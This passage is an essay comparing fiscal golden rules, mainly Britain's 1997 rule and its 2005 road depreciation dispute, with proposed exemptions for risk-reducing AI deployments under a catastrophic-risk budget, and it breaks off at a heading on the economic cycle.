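# Golden rules for public investment as a precedent for exempting risk-reducing AI deployments

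## What is a golden rule, and what would its counterpart be for AI risk?

Fiscal rules are limits that governments set on their own taxing, spending and borrowing. A golden rule is a fiscal rule that lets a government borrow to pay for investment but requires it to cover day-to-day spending from revenue. Britain adopted a golden rule in 1998 and follows a version of it today; Brazil, Japan and New York City have had comparable arrangements. All of them exempt investment from a limit that applies to other spending, so governments have reason to care what counts as investment.

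Some AI safety researchers have borrowed the language of budgets to propose a cap on the total risk of catastrophe that AI developers may impose on the public. Such a cap would invite requests to exempt AI systems that are supposed to make catastrophe less likely, just as limits on government budgets invite requests to exempt spending that does good in the long run. The history of golden rules gives some basis for guessing how such an exemption would work out.

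### Deficits, investment and the current budget

A government that spends more than it raises in a year runs a deficit and borrows the difference, which is known as net borrowing in British official statistics. According to the glossary of the Office for National Statistics (ONS), people also use "deficit" for a shortfall on the current budget alone. The golden rule depends on distinguishing these two shortfalls.

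Current spending pays for the running of the state, such as wages, benefits, supplies and interest on debt. Investment, or capital spending, creates or improves an asset that people will use for years, such as a road or a hospital. Depreciation is an estimate of the value that assets lose each year as they wear out. Gross investment is the total amount invested, and subtracting depreciation from it gives net investment.

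The current budget is revenue minus current spending minus depreciation. Depreciation belongs in it because a bridge that loses a thirtieth of its value this year has served this year's taxpayers, who on this reasoning should bear that part of the cost. With R for revenue, C for current spending, D for depreciation and I for gross investment, the current surplus is

S = R − C − D

In HM Treasury's *PSF Bulletin November 2025* (2025), a monthly release from Britain's finance ministry, net borrowing is the sum of the current budget deficit and net investment. That gives

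B = −S + (I − D) = C + I − R

Depreciation drops out of the second equation, so it affects whether the government passes the test but not how much it must borrow.

A golden rule requires S to be zero or more. Britain's 1998 version applied that test over a whole economic cycle, so a surplus on the current budget in a better year could offset a deficit in a bad one, according to the ONS guide to the public finances. The present version requires the current budget to be on course for balance or surplus by 2029-30, according to the Institute for Government's *Current UK fiscal rules*. Neither version limits B, because a government can borrow any amount for investment and still pass. Both therefore came with a second rule about debt. In 1998 the government promised to keep net debt below 40% of national income, and today a wider measure of debt must be falling relative to national income.

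British figures show how much can depend on where the line is drawn between current spending and investment. The *Brief guide to the public finances* (2026), from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent forecaster that judges whether the government is meeting its rules, puts revenue for 2026-27 at £1,316 billion and spending at £1,449 billion. Of the resulting £133 billion deficit, £41 billion is the current deficit and the other £92 billion pays for net investment. For 2029-30, the year that the rule tests, the OBR expects the government to pass with £15 billion to spare. That is about 1% of what the public sector spends now, so moving that amount across the line would either double the margin or wipe it out, depending on the direction.

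### What relabelling does to the accounts

For example, a government might have revenue of 100, current spending of 98 including depreciation, and investment of 10 net of depreciation. It passes the golden rule because it has a current surplus of 2, and it borrows 8 to cover the rest of its investment.

Now suppose officials describe 5 of the current spending as investment. It might be for work on school roofs, where patching a leak is maintenance, replacing the roof is an improvement, and many jobs fall in between. This is relabelling, which means describing an unchanged item as part of an exempt class so that it escapes a limit.

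| | Original accounts | 5 relabelled as investment | New room then spent on wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Current spending | 98 | 93 | 98 |
| Investment | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Current surplus | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Borrowing | 8 | 8 | 13 |

In the second column, relabelling has raised the surplus from 2 to 7, but borrowing is still 8. If the government stopped there, only the accuracy of the accounts would suffer. The third column is more worrying. A government with a surplus of 7 can spend another 5 on wages and report the same surplus of 2 it started with, while borrowing 13. On the original definitions it would fail the test, with current spending of 103 and a current deficit of 3.

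Depreciation slowly corrects for relabelling. If accountants write off the relabelled 5 over five years, they charge 1 a year to the current budget until the whole amount has been counted. A government that relabelled 5 every year would, after five years, face depreciation of 5 a year on its earlier relabellings and gain nothing further from relabelling. If the assumed life is thirty years, the correction takes thirty years, and under a rule that ignores depreciation it never happens.

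### A budget for catastrophic risk

The AI counterpart needs a limit before it can have an exemption. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses risk tolerance, the level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. It recommends expressing this as probability times severity per unit of time or, where severity is hard to measure, as a numerical probability for a described scenario. One of its examples is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

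Campos and colleagues write that a numerical risk tolerance can work as a "budget" that developers may "spend" up to the limit and divide among the capabilities they want to build. A developer that wants better coding ability, which brings a risk of AI-assisted cyberattack, could allot more of its budget to that risk. If its safeguards cannot keep the risk within the tolerance, it has to stop development until they can. The researchers want regulators to choose the figure through a democratic process, and they point to American aviation, where the regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They concede that any such budget for AI would require tying test scores to real-world harm, which remains difficult.

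An AI risk budget is a fixed total of catastrophic risk that a developer, or all developers together, may impose in a period. It needs a unit, and in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose expected harm per year for risks of misuse. For each route to harm, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success. They then subtract the same product for a world without AI and add up the differences. The inputs to this formula are weak. They chose their cyberattack figures for illustration, apart from an outside estimate of total cybercrime damage, and they judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number.

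Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, apply the budget to a single AI system. They split its expected harm among datasets, hardware and models, give each part a maximum, and require only that the sum of the risks stay within the sum of the maximums. A model can therefore exceed its maximum if the hardware leaves enough of its allowance unused. This is a research proposal, and it moves allowances within a budget without exempting anything from it.

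### Exemption and netting

A risk-reducing deployment is a use of an AI system that is said to lower catastrophic risk overall, although it may add some risk. For example, a system that searches software for flaws can help defenders repair them, but an attacker who got hold of the system could use the same findings. Gross risk is the risk the deployment adds, and net risk is gross risk minus the risk the deployment removes elsewhere.

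These terms don't correspond directly to the ones that risk managers normally use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 review, distinguishes inherent risk, before safeguards, from residual risk, after them. Both concern the harm a system may do, whereas net risk also accounts for harm from other sources that the system prevents. The review also describes marginal risk, the difference in risk from a chosen baseline. AI developers have variously used human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models as the baseline, and the review warns that total risk can rise undetected when baselines shift.

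Suppose a developer has a risk budget of 10 units a year, where each unit is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. It runs a coding assistant that adds 4 units, a biology research tool that adds 3 and a customer-service agent that adds 2, for a total of 9. The budget exempts risk-reducing deployments, and the developer now classifies the biology tool as one because it might speed up vaccine research. Measured risk falls to 6, but the tool has the same users and abilities as before, and if the vaccine benefit is imaginary, the actual risk is still 9. As with the government's wages, the larger effect is that the developer can then release another system that adds 4 units and report a total of 10 when the actual risk is 13.

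If the benefit is real, netting is an alternative to exempting the deployment. The regulator counts the deployment's gross risk and subtracts the reduction that the developer can show. The two methods give different results for the same biology tool, as the following figures show, assuming the regulator measures the reduction correctly.

| Risk the tool removes elsewhere | Net risk | Counted under an exemption | Counted under netting |
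|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

An exemption gives the right total only when the tool removes exactly as much risk as it adds. If the tool removes less, the total understates the risk, and if it removes more, the developer gets too little credit. But an exemption needs only a yes or a no, while netting needs two uncertain estimates. Unlike an exemption, netting also raises the question of whether a developer may use the −2 in the last row to make room for something dangerous.

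The formula from Anterola and colleagues could handle netting unchanged. A defensive tool that made attacks less likely to succeed would enter the sum as a negative term, although their own cyber calculations cover only routes by which AI increases risk. A golden rule instead exempts investment from the test, whether or not the investment later pays for itself. The fiscal equivalent of netting would be to count all the borrowing and subtract any returns the government could demonstrate.

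### How far the comparison reaches

A golden rule and an AI risk budget both limit a total and exempt a class of items for the good they are expected to do. In both, those bound by the limit gain from a generous reading of the exempt class. If governments stretched the category of investment under those conditions, AI developers might stretch the category of risk reduction. This analogy is only as strong as the match between the conditions, but the concern doesn't rest on public finance alone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists the gaming of definitions to escape regulation as a known weakness of schemes that sort AI systems into classes.

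Much depends on the classifier, the person or body that decides whether an item is exempt. In British statistics this is the ONS, which records transactions by their economic substance, even where that differs from their legal form. In the worked examples, anyone can check the borrowing of 8 against the bonds the government sold, however it labelled the spending. But the 9 units of catastrophic risk can only be estimated, and the estimate may come from the developer.

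Nobody appears to have proposed a golden rule for AI risk, although some existing rules are already less strict about protective uses of AI. The closest proposal is *Risk Contracts*, a LessWrong post from about 2016, which suggested tradable permits for the risk of destroying the world, modeled on carbon permits. Anyone who wanted to run a dangerous experiment would have to buy enough permits to cover its risk, and no class of experiment was exempt. The post tentatively suggested an initial allotment of 10^-15 for each person alive, or about seven in a million for all of humanity.

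Readers of the post objected that no one can measure such small probabilities. One also noticed that the share of the budget used depended on how people described their actions. Seven rounds of Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver use seven sixths of a person's budget if each round counts separately, but about 72% of it if all seven count as one event. The author replied that the difference is negligible when probabilities are small. The arithmetic is correct, but the reply doesn't address other ways of redescribing a risk.

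There is also no limit yet from which to exempt AI deployments, because as of December 2026 no regulator enforces a numerical budget for catastrophic AI risk. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI and notes that no major jurisdiction has set them. The laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's survey *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). American bills define a catastrophe using thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS. These thresholds determine which events count as catastrophes but don't limit how probable a developer may make them.

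The companies' own policies have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no developer that stated its risk tolerance as severity times probability. One developer, xAI, gave a figure for misuse of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but attached no probability to it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) still described thresholds in the field as largely qualitative or based on capabilities, with phrases too loose to enforce consistently, such as "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon. The European Union's code of practice for AI models comes closer to a budget, because providers must define measurable tiers of risk before they decide on a release. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

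## Why exempt investment, and does the exemption achieve its purpose?

Supporters of golden rules argue that borrowing for investment is fair between generations, that exempting investment keeps governments from neglecting roads and schools to meet a borrowing limit, and that good investment pays for itself. These arguments rest on different premises, and each would justify a somewhat different rule.

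### Fairness between generations

A bridge that opens this year may carry traffic for decades, so many of its future users are still too young to pay tax. If the people who use a service ought to pay for it, this year's taxpayers shouldn't pay for the whole bridge. Borrowing lets the government collect part of the money from later users, but the government has to repay the debt while the bridge is still in use, or some of the cost will fall on taxpayers who get no benefit from it.

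Bassetto and Sargent (2005), in *Politics and Efficiency of Separating Capital and Ordinary Government Budgets*, recast this as an argument about efficiency. Voters who pay the full cost of a bridge but expect to use it for only part of its life will vote for too few bridges. The simplest version of their model has two periods. The old live only in the first, the young live through both, and a new generation arrives for the second. Everyone alive pays the same tax, and each unit of a public good costs each taxpayer one unit of money. The good loses a share δ of its value between the periods, and people value a benefit in the second period at β times the same benefit now. It is efficient to keep building until the first-period benefit of the last unit falls to

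1 − β(1 − δ)

It is efficient to build until the first-period benefit of another unit falls to 1 − β(1 − δ). This is less than the unit's cost of 1 because part of it survives into the second period. Under a balanced budget, the old want to stop sooner, at a benefit of 1, since they won't be there to use what is left. If the government borrows a share x of the cost and repays it in the second period, the old pay only 1 − x, so they want to build until the benefit falls to 1 − x. When x equals β(1 − δ), both the old and the young choose the efficient amount. With β at 0.96 and depreciation δ at 6%, x is about 0.9. Today's taxpayers cover the remaining tenth, roughly what they would pay to rent the asset.

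Bassetto and Sargent then fitted a version of their model with realistic lifespans to American population data. Under a balanced budget, voters nationally would approve long-lived infrastructure only if it returned at least $1.20 per dollar. In Illinois the threshold was $1.43, because people who expect to move to another state care less about infrastructure they will leave behind. When the government could borrow the full cost of investment and had to repay it gradually, both thresholds fell to $1.03. The welfare gain was small, however. For assets that wear out at 6% a year, moving from a balanced budget to the efficient policy was worth about 0.01% of consumption at the federal level and 0.09% in Illinois.

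On these figures, the case for a golden rule is much stronger for a state or city than for a nation. That fits the history. Bassetto and Sargent point out that American states have kept such rules, while most national governments abandoned them in the twentieth century.

### Protection against cuts

When a government must reduce its deficit, cutting wages and pensions hurts identifiable people at once, while postponing a railway hurts people who may never know what they missed. Politicians therefore cut investment further than a careful comparison of the options would justify. If investment doesn't count towards the deficit limit, cutting it no longer helps them comply.

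Tkačevs (2020), in *Secular Decline in Public Investment*, a study for Latvia's central bank, cites an OECD estimate that cuts to public investment made up a third of the measures member countries took to improve their finances between 2010 and 2013. Investment averaged under 9% of government spending in his own sample, so it was cut far out of proportion to its share of spending.

In *Public Investment*, the Danish economist Torben Andersen (2023) doubts that politicians are generally biased against investment. He observes that ministers enjoy opening new buildings, while better teaching takes years to show results and attracts less notice. He also cites an IMF estimate that the average inefficiency in public investment is about 30%. He accepts that maintenance in particular may lose out. But much maintenance counts as current spending, so exempting investment gives a government no reason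 to protect it from cuts.

### The claim that investment pays for itself

Public investment pays for itself only if it raises output enough for the extra tax revenue to cover its cost with interest. In a review for the OECD, *Is there a Case for Sophisticated Balanced-Budget Rules?*, Fatás (2005) found that the argument for exempting investment on these grounds lacks strong empirical support. He considered transparency and fairness between generations the best reasons for a golden rule, but left open whether they justify exempting investment completely.

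Andersen explains why few projects would pass the test. Critical infrastructure may recover its cost through user charges and its effects on the economy, but a nursing home probably won't. Suppose a nursing home costs 100 and gives the public benefits worth 150, of which 20 return to the government as fees and taxes. The government should build it, but will eventually have to raise the other 80 from taxpayers. In Andersen's view, borrowing is unproblematic up to the revenue a project brings in, and the government must set money aside in each year's budget to cover the rest. His test doesn't depend on whether the money buys a physical asset.

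### Teachers and office blocks

The arguments for exempting investment are about spending that benefits the future, but national accounts define investment by what the government acquires, such as buildings, machinery, software and weapons systems. A teacher's salary therefore counts as current spending, although the teacher may raise pupils' earnings and tax payments for forty years. An office block for civil servants counts as investment, even though it may only replace one that was good enough. Andersen lists education, health and day-care as areas where current spending can raise later employment and wages. A rule that favours physical assets may draw money away from these areas.

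Admitting teachers' pay to the exempt class would remove that distortion but leave no obvious place to stop, because nurses get patients back to work and day-care lets parents take jobs. Blesse, Dorn and Lay (2023), in *Reforming EU Fiscal Governance*, warn that governments could reinterpret social benefits as investment, and they want a narrow definition confined to spending that creates new capital. Such a definition will exempt some spending that it shouldn't and exclude some that it should exempt. But outsiders can check compliance more easily, because it is easier to confirm that a building exists than to estimate what a year of teaching will be worth in 2060.

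Governments have also used other criteria to decide which spending to exempt. *Government Investment and the European Stability and Growth Pact* (Bassetto and Lepetyuk, 2007) reports that most golden rules of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries distinguished ordinary from extraordinary expenses, and that wars were the largest extraordinary expenses. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed excluding some public investment in the energy transition from the deficit that EU rules limit, according to Energy Cities' *Green Golden Rule* (2026). To qualify, spending would have to be investment and also serve a purpose such as making Europe less dependent on foreign energy. An exemption for "risk-reducing" AI deployments would depend on purpose alone, since the same AI system may serve a defender or an attacker.

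### Gross or net investment

A government whose roads are worth 100 and wear out at 6 a year must invest 6 a year to maintain them. If the exemption covers gross investment, the government can borrow that 6 every year, and after ten years it owes 60 more for the same roads. If the exemption covers only net investment, the government has to pay for the replacement from revenue. Britain's golden rule exempts only net investment, since depreciation counts against the current budget.

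Bassetto and Lepetyuk used the voting model to estimate how much this choice matters under the EU's deficit cap of 3% of national income. The table gives the return, in cents per dollar, on the least valuable project that voters would approve. Under an efficient rule, that return would be 100 cents. The European figures are medians for eight euro countries, and the researchers assumed depreciation of 3% a year for infrastructure and 6% for other assets.

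| Rule | Euro countries, infrastructure | Euro countries, other assets | US states, infrastructure | US states, other assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 120 | 114 | 148 | 133 |
| Gross investment exempt | 84 | 78 | 76 | 68 |
| Net investment exempt | 98.5 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 96.5 |

Exempting gross investment leads governments to build too much instead of too little. For assets other than infrastructure in Europe, this error is larger than the one the exemption was meant to correct, since voters would approve projects that return only 78 cents on the dollar. The earlier paper by Bassetto and Sargent found that full borrowing worked well, but in that model the government had to repay a fraction of its debt every year. The EU's cap requires no such repayment, so a government can pay the interest, renew the debt and leave the cost to people who live after the asset has worn out. Exempting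 only net investment brings repayment forward and gets close to the efficient result.

A net exemption requires someone to estimate depreciation, and Bassetto and Lepetyuk caution that each added complication gives governments another way to game the accounts. It also offers little to countries that have let their assets decay. Blesse and colleagues find that public investment in the EU's most indebted members from 2013 to 2019 was on average too low to offset depreciation. A strict net rule would have given such a country no room to borrow until it had raised investment out of revenue. Blesse and colleagues still favour a net exemption, combined with a cap on the deficit.

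### Do limits depress investment, and do exemptions raise it?

The protection argument depends on ordinary fiscal rules reducing investment, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Tkačevs compared public investment within each of 35 OECD countries from 1995 to 2015 as the country's rules became stricter or looser, controlling for debt, growth, population and other influences. When caps on total spending tightened by one standard deviation on an IMF index, public investment fell by 0.09% of national income, from an average of 3.65%.

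Tkačevs found no clear effect from rules on the budget balance until he separated golden rules from the others. Where the rule counted investment, each additional point on the index was associated with a fall in public investment of about 0.04% of national income, an estimate that was barely statistically significant. Under golden rules, investment rose by about 0.1% per point. But the only countries with golden rules were Germany, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand and Britain, and governments that already favour investment may be more likely to adopt one. Tkačevs cautions that the numbers are small, and he attributes most of the long decline in public investment to other causes.

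Blesse and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of national and local rules. Ten found no statistically significant effect on total investment, four found a reduction, two found an increase, and the rest looked only at particular kinds of investment. This count is weaker evidence of no effect than it appears, because studies can easily miss an effect as small as the one Tkačevs measured. Potrafke's survey *The economic consequences of fiscal rules* (2023), which received funding from a German employers' campaign group, also concludes that the research doesn't show that rules reduce investment. A study of 23 EU countries did find a reduction, mainly in recessions, but Potrafke was unconvinced, partly because its check on cause and effect dealt with the business cycle and not with the rules themselves.

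Some other studies point to larger effects. Chmura studied EU countries from 1995 to 2019 and found that tightening fiscal rules by one standard deviation went with a fall in investment of almost 0.4% of national income, four times Tkačevs's figure for spending caps. Limits on debt had the strongest effect. In *The fiscal and macroeconomic effects of fiscal rules*, Lehtimäki (2025) covered 106 countries from 1985 to 2021 and found that results varied greatly with the type of rule. The effects were clearest on debt and deficits, but there were also some on investment.

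Research on exemptions themselves is scarcer. Potrafke describes a study of 75 countries in which governments reducing their deficits cut investment only where their fiscal rules were inflexible. The researchers counted a rule as flexible if it exempted investment, adjusted for the business cycle or had an escape clause, so the result can't be credited to the exemption alone. According to Blesse and colleagues, two studies of advanced economies found no significant effect from rules that favour investment. Among Italian municipalities, clauses that allowed more capital spending increased investment, but also reduced current spending and widened deficits. More recently, Institut Delors' *The reformed EU fiscal framework in action* found that the EU's new allowances for reform, investment and defence help governments maintain or raise public investment, whereas investment fell sharply under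 the rules in force after the euro crisis.

Even a correctly labelled exemption can fail to produce new investment. In 2025 Germany set up a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality, exempt from its normal borrowing limit. Germany's council of economic advisers, the Sachverständigenrat (2025), wrote that the fund would bring lasting gains only if it paid for investment that the government had not already planned. Höslinger and Lay (2026), in *Monitoring der Investitionen des Bundes*, calculate that at least three quarters of the fund's borrowing in 2025 went to purposes other than additional investment, though they expect the share may fall if the government keeps to its plans. The research institute IW (2025) estimated a lower share, about 40%, for the federal government's plans for 2025 to 2029.

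The government could do this without misdescribing any spending. It cut investment in its core budget and moved items into the fund, and federal investment rose by only €1.3 billion from 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *German government misappropriated 95 per cent of new debt for infrastructure* (2026). A bridge moved from the ordinary budget to an exempt fund still counts as investment, but moving it frees room in the ordinary budget for other spending. The same thing happens whenever a government adds an exemption to an existing limit without tightening the limit to match.

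### Testing the arguments on risk-reducing AI

With no AI risk budget in force to study, one can only ask whether the premises hold.

The protection argument applies fairly well to AI. Suppose a developer may add 10 units of gross risk a year and wants to earn as much as possible from them. A coding assistant adds 4 units and earns $400 million, or $100 million per unit. A system that helps hospitals find flaws in their software adds 3 units and removes 5 elsewhere, but hospitals can pay only $60 million for it, or $20 million per unit. When the developer runs short of units, it drops the hospital system, even though that system makes a catastrophe less likely. This happens because a limit on gross risk counts the risk a product adds but gives no credit for the risk it removes.

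This bias exists only if the limit binds and protective uses earn less per unit of risk than other products. Many probably do, because much of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers. But banks and software companies pay for security, and a developer may value the publicity from a defensive release, as a minister values the publicity from opening a bridge. If developers would have released a protective system anyway, exempting it has the same result as Germany's fund. A developer with 3 units of protective deployments inside its budget of 10 could claim the exemption for them and use the freed 3 units for other products. Gross risk could then reach 13 with no new protection, even if every deployment were labeled correctly. To prevent this, the regulator would have to cut the budget to 7 when it introduced the exemption.

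Fairness is harder to establish, because the people who receive the protection may not be the ones who bear the risk. A company might sell a system that finds software flaws to large banks, which use it to repair their software. If attackers steal a copy, they can use it against clinics and town councils that cannot afford the system. The total risk may have fallen even though the clinics' risk has risen. This matters less for a catastrophe that would kill almost everyone, since everyone shares both the danger and the protection.

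The fairness argument for borrowing, that later users should pay their share, is also hard to apply to the risk of a catastrophe. A government bond moves part of the cost of a bridge to its later users, but no financial instrument can move present risk to the people who benefit later. A biology system that speeds up vaccine research may endanger people this year and mainly protect people ten years from now. The people exposed might accept this for their children's sake, but they would be bearing the risk for later generations rather than sharing it with them.

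An exemption for risk-reducing AI depends on the least supported argument for a golden rule, which is that investment pays for itself. A nursing home can be worth building even if it never earns back the money spent on it, because it provides care. A risk-reducing deployment adds some catastrophic risk and is supposed to remove more, so if it removes less than it adds, it isn't risk-reducing. It may still bring cheaper medicines or better software, but those are reasons to allow a larger risk budget for useful products in general.

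A deployment that reduces risk at first can also come to increase it. Suppose a flaw-finding system adds 1 unit of risk a year for as long as people can use it. Defenders use it to repair flaws, which removes 4 units of risk in the first year. As the easy flaws run out, repairs remove only 2 units in the second year, 1 in the third and 0.5 in the fourth. The net change in risk over the four years is therefore −3, −1, 0 and +0.5. A regulator who granted a permanent exemption based on the first year's figures would, by the fourth year, be exempting a deployment that increases the risk of catastrophe. Ignoring the decline in benefits would repeat the mistake of exempting gross investment, which ignores depreciation.

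## What was disputed under Britain's golden rule of 1997?

The Labour government that took office in Britain in May 1997 promised to borrow only for investment, a commitment known as the golden rule. Gordon Brown, its Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister), built his reputation for prudence on that promise, but by 2005 he was in danger of breaking it. Opponents accused him of evading the rule by getting statisticians to count road repairs as investment and by changing the dates of the economic cycle. Critics also objected to public buildings that private firms financed under long contracts, but that complaint mainly concerned the government's limit on debt.

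### The rules and how the Treasury tested them

The golden rule, as worded in HM Treasury's *Stability and Investment for the Long Term* (1998), required ministers to "borrow only to invest and not to fund current spending" over the economic cycle as a whole. A companion rule, which the Treasury called the sustainable investment rule, limited net debt to 40% of national income. The Treasury also planned to almost double net investment, to about 1.5% of national income, to make up for past cuts to capital spending.

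The Treasury used the national accounts' definition of investment, as Andrew Smith, a Treasury minister, confirmed in a written parliamentary answer in January 2002 (Hansard, 2002). He added that ONS used an economic model to estimate depreciation for the whole of government. ONS statisticians therefore decided what counted as investment and estimated how fast assets wore out, but the Treasury decided when an economic cycle began and ended.

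The dating of the cycle depended on the output gap, which is the difference between what the economy produces and what it could produce without pushing up inflation. The gap can't be observed directly, so the Treasury had to estimate it. Emmerson (2005), in *Bending the rules?*, explained that the Treasury started a new cycle when its estimate turned from negative to positive. It then expressed each year's current surplus or deficit as a share of national income and added up the shares. Emmerson was deputy director of the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an independent research institute that followed the rule closely. His colleague Frayne (2005), in *Meeting the golden rule?*, set out the Treasury's figures at the time of the March 2005 Budget.

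| Financial year | Current budget, % of national income |
|---|---|
| 1999-2000 | +2.2 |
| 2000-01 | +2.2 |
| 2001-02 | +1.0 |
| 2002-03 | −1.3 |
| 2003-04 | −1.8 |
| 2004-05 | −1.4 |
| 2005-06 (forecast) | −0.5 |
| Sum | +0.4 |

Brown was on course to meet the rule with about £6 billion to spare, because three early surpluses slightly outweighed four later deficits. A correction to the figures for 1999 would help him as much as a tax rise in 2005, although only the tax rise would bring in money. Allowing for the usual forecasting errors, Frayne estimated that Brown's probability of meeting the rule had fallen from 82% in 2002 to 63% in March 2005 on the Treasury's forecasts, and was 45% on the IFS's own forecast.

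The golden rule exempted borrowing for investment, but the debt limit still restricted it. In *The fiscal rules and policy framework*, a 2009 review for the IFS, Chote, Emmerson and Tetlow calculated how much a government with a balanced current budget could borrow for investment under both rules. They assumed real growth of 2.5% a year and inflation of 2.5%, so national income grows by about 5% a year in cash terms. Debt can then grow at the same rate without rising as a share of national income. With debt at 40% of national income, the government can borrow 5% of 40%, or 2% of national income, every year.

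In the long run, relabelling could not raise total borrowing above about 2% of national income, because relabelled spending still added to debt, which had its own limit. In the short run, the debt limit left a good deal of room. In 2002 the Treasury forecast that debt would stay only slightly above 30% of national income, and it had reached just 36% in 2006-07. For most of the period, Brown had more reason to worry about the golden rule than about the debt limit.

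### The road depreciation case

In February 2005 the ONS announced a change to the road spending figures that would help Brown meet the golden rule. The Statistics Commission, an official watchdog on government statistics, investigated and published its findings in June. Its *Revisions to Public Sector Finances* (2005) traces the problem to a mismatch between two accounting methods.

The Highways Agency, which ran England's motorways and trunk roads, used renewals accounting. It assumed it would keep the roads in a fixed condition, so it recorded the necessary repairs as current spending and charged no depreciation unless the roads had clearly deteriorated. ONS used the agency's spending figures unadjusted, but also estimated depreciation on all central government assets, including these roads. When ONS calculated the current budget, it therefore subtracted the cost of the same wear twice,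 once as repairs and once as depreciation.

The ONS could correct this either by taking the roads out of its depreciation estimate or by keeping the depreciation and counting the repairs as investment. The invented figures below include road repairs of 4 and depreciation of 4 on the same roads.

| | Counted twice | Depreciation removed | Repairs moved to investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 100 |
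| Current spending | 94 | 94 | 90 |
| Depreciation | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Current surplus | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Gross investment | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Borrowing | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both corrections raise the current surplus by 4 and leave borrowing unchanged. The ONS chose to remove the depreciation, so no spending moved from one category to the other. The actual correction was about £0.4 billion a year from 1998-99. The Commission estimated that it would add around £3 billion to the surplus over the seven-year cycle.

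ONS had known about the problem for more than two years. Its staff first noticed it in October 2002, while reviewing a paper on measuring the output of road services, and raised it with Treasury statisticians and accountants in July 2003. That November an ONS panel, the National Accounts Methods Board, considered whether road maintenance is current or capital spending. The board said there was no right or wrong answer, though most members preferred to class it as capital.

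The board then asked Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, for its view. Eurostat wrote in February 2004 that renewals spending measures investment and depreciation jointly, and that ONS had to allow for this when converting the agency's figures. A month later, some people at ONS still didn't accept that ONS was counting anything twice. The board was due to return to the subject in November but ran out of time.

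By then ONS had adopted a new policy, recommended by an official review two years earlier, which allowed it to correct the monthly public finance figures without waiting for agreement on the national accounts. In December 2004 ONS's public finance statisticians decided to go ahead with the correction. They hoped to make it in January but hadn't finished checking the data, and on 3 February they warned the Treasury that they might miss the March release as well. A meeting with Treasury accountants and statisticians settled the main questions a few days later. The head of ONS, Len Cook, first heard of the correction on 9 February, and Treasury ministers heard on 15 February.

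ONS announced the change on 18 February, less than a month before the Budget and with a general election expected in May. It gave no figures for another ten days, and in the meantime journalists published their own accounts. The Irish Times' *January tax revenue jump helps Brown defend policy* reported that ONS had decided to classify some current spending on roads as capital. Harrison (2005), in *Golden Brown gets helping hand from ONS*, took the change to cover all £5 billion that Britain spent on road repairs each year, and questioned whether laying out road cones counted as investment. Sources told the trade magazine Public Finance that the sum was £2 billion to £2.5 billion a year, from which *Roads ride to the aid of Golden Rule* (2005) calculated a £10 billion buffer for Brown. The true annual figure was about a fifth of the magazine's and less than a tenth of Harrison's.

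ONS was partly to blame for the confusion. The Commission said some documents had unhelpfully used "reclassification" as shorthand for the change's apparent effect. ONS also didn't finally choose between the two methods until 24 February, so the first reports described an option that was still open. When ONS published the figures, it insisted that this was no "conceptual reclassification", as the news report *Brown gets fiscal boost* recorded. But when MPs questioned Brown the following month, The Independent's *Chancellor hits out over spending claims* still described £3.4 billion of road maintenance as newly counted capital investment.

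The correction mattered because Brown had so little to spare. According to Frayne's figures, Brown's margin was £8 billion in December 2004 and £11 billion after the road correction. By the Budget on 16 March, other changes had reduced it to £6 billion. Without the correction it would have been about £3 billion. Michael Fallon, a Conservative MP on the Treasury Select Committee, told Brown that the road correction and a £3.1 billion change to the figures for Network Rail, the company that ran the railway tracks, together exceeded the £6 billion margin. Brown replied that ONS reclassified items in both directions and accused Fallon of impugning its integrity.

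Some evidence supports Brown's reply. The release that contained the road correction also raised estimated public spending in 2003-04 by over £1 billion, which offset about half of the correction's effect up to that year. In May the ONS cut the cumulative surplus by another £2 billion, and analysts lowered their estimate of the margin to £4 billion, according to The Independent's *Twin blow to Brown over borrowing limits* (2005).

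The Commission found the case for the correction convincing and saw no evidence that Treasury ministers or policy officials had intervened improperly. It worked mainly from documents that ONS supplied, and it relied on a written assurance from the Treasury about when ministers learned of the change. It also noted that the records of the December decision were unclear, and an improper conversation might not appear in them. But ONS had not corrected the same mistake in its figures for roads in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Doing so would have helped Brown further, so the omission is evidence against a plan to rescue him.

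On this evidence, the road case was a justified correction that critics mistook for relabelling. Public Finance's *Public sceptical about statistics, finds ONS* (2005) reports that Frayne called the timing convenient but saw no evidence that ONS had acted improperly. It also describes research, published on the same day as the road figures, in which members of the public said they believed the government manipulated official statistics. Even a correct decision couldn't easily overcome that suspicion when it favoured a Chancellor close to his limit.

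The board's failure to find a right answer did less harm to the golden rule than one might expect. In the table, the current surplus is 4 whether ONS treats the repairs as current or capital, provided it treats depreciation consistently. The surplus is the same because Britain's rule deducted depreciation and the repairs exactly offset the wear. If the rule had exempted gross investment and ignored depreciation, moving the repairs to investment would have raised the measured surplus from 6 to 10, and the classification of maintenance would have been worth disputing.

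### The dates of the economic cycle

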